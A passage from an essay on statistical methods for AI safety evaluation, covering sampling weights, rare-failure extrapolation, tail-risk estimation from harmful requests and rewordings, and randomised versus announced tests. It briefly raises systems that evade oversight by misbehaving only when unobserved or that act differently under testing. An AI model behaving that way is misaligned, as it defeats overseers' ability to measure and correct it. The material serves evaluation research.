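In the 5% of samples that include a failure from outside the group, that single failure adds 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, making it twenty times too high. The weighted estimate is right on average only because it is occasionally far too high and otherwise zero. This is a milder version of the problem in Basu's elephant example.

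Being partly right about where failures occur is more dangerous. Suppose the suspect group fails 1% of the time, as expected, but an equal number of failures come from other requests, so the true overall rate is 2 in 10,000. The evaluator will usually find about five failures in the suspect group and none outside it, and report a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.4 in 10,000. The reported error is this small because the usual formula estimates zero variance for a group with no observed failures. The real standard error is 4.5 in 10,000, the same as for a plain random sample of 1,000. The fiftyfold gain in precision therefore depended on the assumption that other requests hardly ever fail, and finding no failures in 500 of them can't confirm that. It would be safer to report the two parts separately, with about 1 in 10,000 from the suspect group and anything from 0 to 60 in 10,000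 from the rest.

Random draws can also indicate how much remains undiscovered when they do turn up failures. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in a share $p$ of requests. The chance of seeing it exactly once in $n$ draws is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and the chance of not seeing it at all is $(1-p)^n$. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum p(1-p)^{n-1} \approx \sum p(1-p)^n,$$

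where the sums run over all kinds of failure. The right-hand side is the expected share of requests with a kind of failure that the sample missed. So if three kinds each appear once in 500 draws, about 0.6% of requests probably have failures of some kind the evaluator hasn't met. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this share that remain valid however long the evaluator keeps sampling. It checks them by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961, where the true share is known. The calculation needs random draws, because a hand-picked set could miss a common kind of failure every time.

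### Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a sample of any practical size will not contain one, even if evaluators have a good idea of where to look. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats estimating the probability of such failures as an open problem. One reason it gives is that a system trying to evade oversight might misbehave only in the rare cases where its overseers would fail to notice.

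Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often very small language models, given several kinds of random text, would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as their top choice. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew the right answers from running 4.3 billion random inputs, but each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

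Some of their methods used forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them, as Kim and colleagues do. These methods don't assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, but they have to find such inputs. The others fit a distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolate. One splits each internal state into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then recombine the parts from 65,000 real states into more than four billion artificial ones and count how many would produce the token. A simpler method assumes the gap between the token's score and the highest score is normally distributed. Importance sampling did best, followed by the independence method. The method that assumed a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

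In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test and were less impressed by importance sampling, because its estimate was often zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Twenty probabilities of about a half, for example, multiply to about one in a million. The method assumes that the components of the model's internal state, suitably rescaled, follow independent Student-t distributions, which produce extreme values more often than normal distributions do.

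Their method was generally more accurate than the independence method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. The independence method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to use alongside other checks, not as a guarantee. Both studies used models with at most four layers and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, so neither shows that these assumptions hold for large systems handling real requests.

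A failure can also be rare because the system produces it only occasionally in response to a given request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly by chance and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This method doesn't assume a shape for the tail, but it requires access to the model's weights and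 a reliable judge of harm.

Such an estimate, however accurate, applies to only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues tried 25 rewordings of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. The evaluator must still choose which requests to study, and that choice can matter far more than the precision of any single estimate.

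Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests in a test to the much larger number a system will receive in use. They estimate the chance of a bad answer for each test request and look at the ten requests with the highest chances. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that the tail has a particular shape, known as Gumbel, which makes

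$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)$$

a straight line when plotted against $\log n$. The ten requests determine the line, and extending it gives the forecast. Suppose one request in 100 has a chance above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 0.1%. The line then predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have about a 2% chance of producing a bad answer.

In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the truth. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest. Their method assumes a shape for the tail, and also that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. The second assumption was true in the experiments because the researchers generated all the requests in the same way and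 then divided them up. Angell and colleagues make the same assumption when they forecast for new requests. They tested their forecasts by randomly splitting the rewordings, so versions of the same request could be on both sides of the split.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release. Such a test set is close to a random sample of real requests, which would justify the second assumption as long as users keep behaving the same way. They warn that attackers may change their requests in response to the system.

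### Tests that developers can anticipate

Developers also adapt to tests that are announced in advance. Suppose a system is weak on 100 topics, its developer has time to fix 20, and the evaluator can test 20. If the evaluator publishes the list of test topics beforehand, the developer fixes those 20 and the system passes every test, although it is still weak on the other 80.

If the evaluator instead draws 20 topics at random after the developer has finished, the system passes about

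$$20 \times \frac{20}{100} = 4$$

of them, whichever topics the developer fixed. The result varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 1.6 topics, but on average it gives the true share, 20%. The developer also has no reason to choose topics for the sake of the test and may as well fix those that matter most to users.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, develops this idea into a game. The evaluator first announces how it will choose the tasks and score the system. The developer then trains the system to get the highest expected score, and the evaluator draws the tasks only after that. The evaluator wants the system to do well on all the tasks that matter to society, but doesn't know all of them.

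They first prove that a published fixed list can fail. If the evaluator is unaware of some tasks, those tasks may matter so much that the system with the best score is not the best for society. This is a claim about what could happen, and a fixed list may do well in a particular case. If the evaluator instead draws a single task at random, the developer does best by maximising the system's average performance over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might draw. Let $\mu$ be how much each task really matters and $\tilde\pi$ the developer's belief about the draw. The loss to society is then at most

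$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where $B$ is the most that the choice of system can change the score on any task. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

If there are 100 equally important topics and the developer thinks the evaluator will draw from 90 of them, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is $0.4B$. If the developer thinks that only 40 are possible, the distance is 0.6 and the bound is $2.4B$, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed $B$.

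So the guarantee depends on what the developer believes. The lottery can encourage work on a task outside the evaluator's pool only if the developer mistakenly thinks the task might be in it. A developer who knows the whole pool has no reason to work on anything else.

Repeating the test makes this worse because each round reveals some of the tasks. Under simple assumptions about how the developer learns, Truong and colleagues' bound after $m$ revealed tasks out of $|\mathcal F|$ is $4Bm/(m+|\mathcal F|)$. With 100 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the bound is $0.67B$ after one round and above $B$ after two. Revealing fewer tasks per round gives the developer less information but makes each score noisier.

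Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding gaps in its coverage, for instance from reports of failures in use, and to draw more test items from them. They simulated this with skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The loss kept growing from round to round without these corrections, but with them it rose at first and then fell. The developers were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how real companies would respond. Correction may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

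### Secrecy or chance

Truong and colleagues describe their random tests as "effectively private benchmarks". A Bayesian could reply that the developer failed the random test because it didn't know the list, so an evaluator could choose 20 topics, keep them secret and get the same result without randomising. This can be checked with the example of the 100 topics. In every row below, the developer has fixed 20 of the 100 topics, so it would pass on 4 of 20 in an accurate test.

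| How the evaluator chooses the 20 topics | Topics passed, on average |
|---|---|
| By hand, published before the fixes | 20 |
| By lot, published before the fixes | 20 |
| By hand, secret, and the developer has no idea what is on the list | 4 |
| By hand, secret, and the developer guesses half the list | 10 |
| By lot from all 100, after the fixes | 4 |
| By lot from a pool of 40 that the developer knows, after the fixes | 10 |

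The Bayesian is right that choosing a list at random doesn't help unless the list is kept secret, since a developer can prepare for a published random list as easily as for any other. A secret list chosen without a lottery can also work as well as one chosen by lottery, provided the developer's fixes are unrelated to the list. This fits the averaging proof, in which a lottery among equally good lists does exactly as well as each of them.

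A person's choices are often predictable. A developer who has read the evaluator's earlier reports may well guess half of the next list, and if the evaluator picks the best list under a prior that the developer also knows, the developer can work out the entire list. If the evaluator instead uses a lottery over all 100 topics, a developer who knows the rule fully can still do no better than 4 on average. This is the worst-case argument for randomising, applied to a real opponent who moves before the draw.

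If the topics are drawn after the developer has finished its fixes, the list also can't leak while the developer is working, because it doesn't exist yet. A list written in advance has to stay secret for months, and if the test runs on the developer's own servers, the first use may expose it. Outsiders can check a lottery that uses public random numbers, as in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, but they can't easily check a private choice of topics.

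Even an honest evaluator may pick topics that the developer seems likely to have neglected. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the system might then fail all 20 tests even though the developer had fixed a fifth of the problems. The evaluator can still estimate the share of problems fixed by giving these topics a higher probability of selection and weighting the results to correct for this.

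Neither a random draw nor secrecy about it can solve the problem in the last row of the table. The lottery correctly measures performance on the pool of 40 topics, half of which the developer has fixed, but the other 60 topics have no chance of selection. The evaluator has to enlarge the pool, and requests from real users can supply topics that neither the evaluator nor the developer thought of. Choosing test items at random also doesn't help if a system behaves differently whenever someone is testing it. Sampling from real use addresses that problem better.
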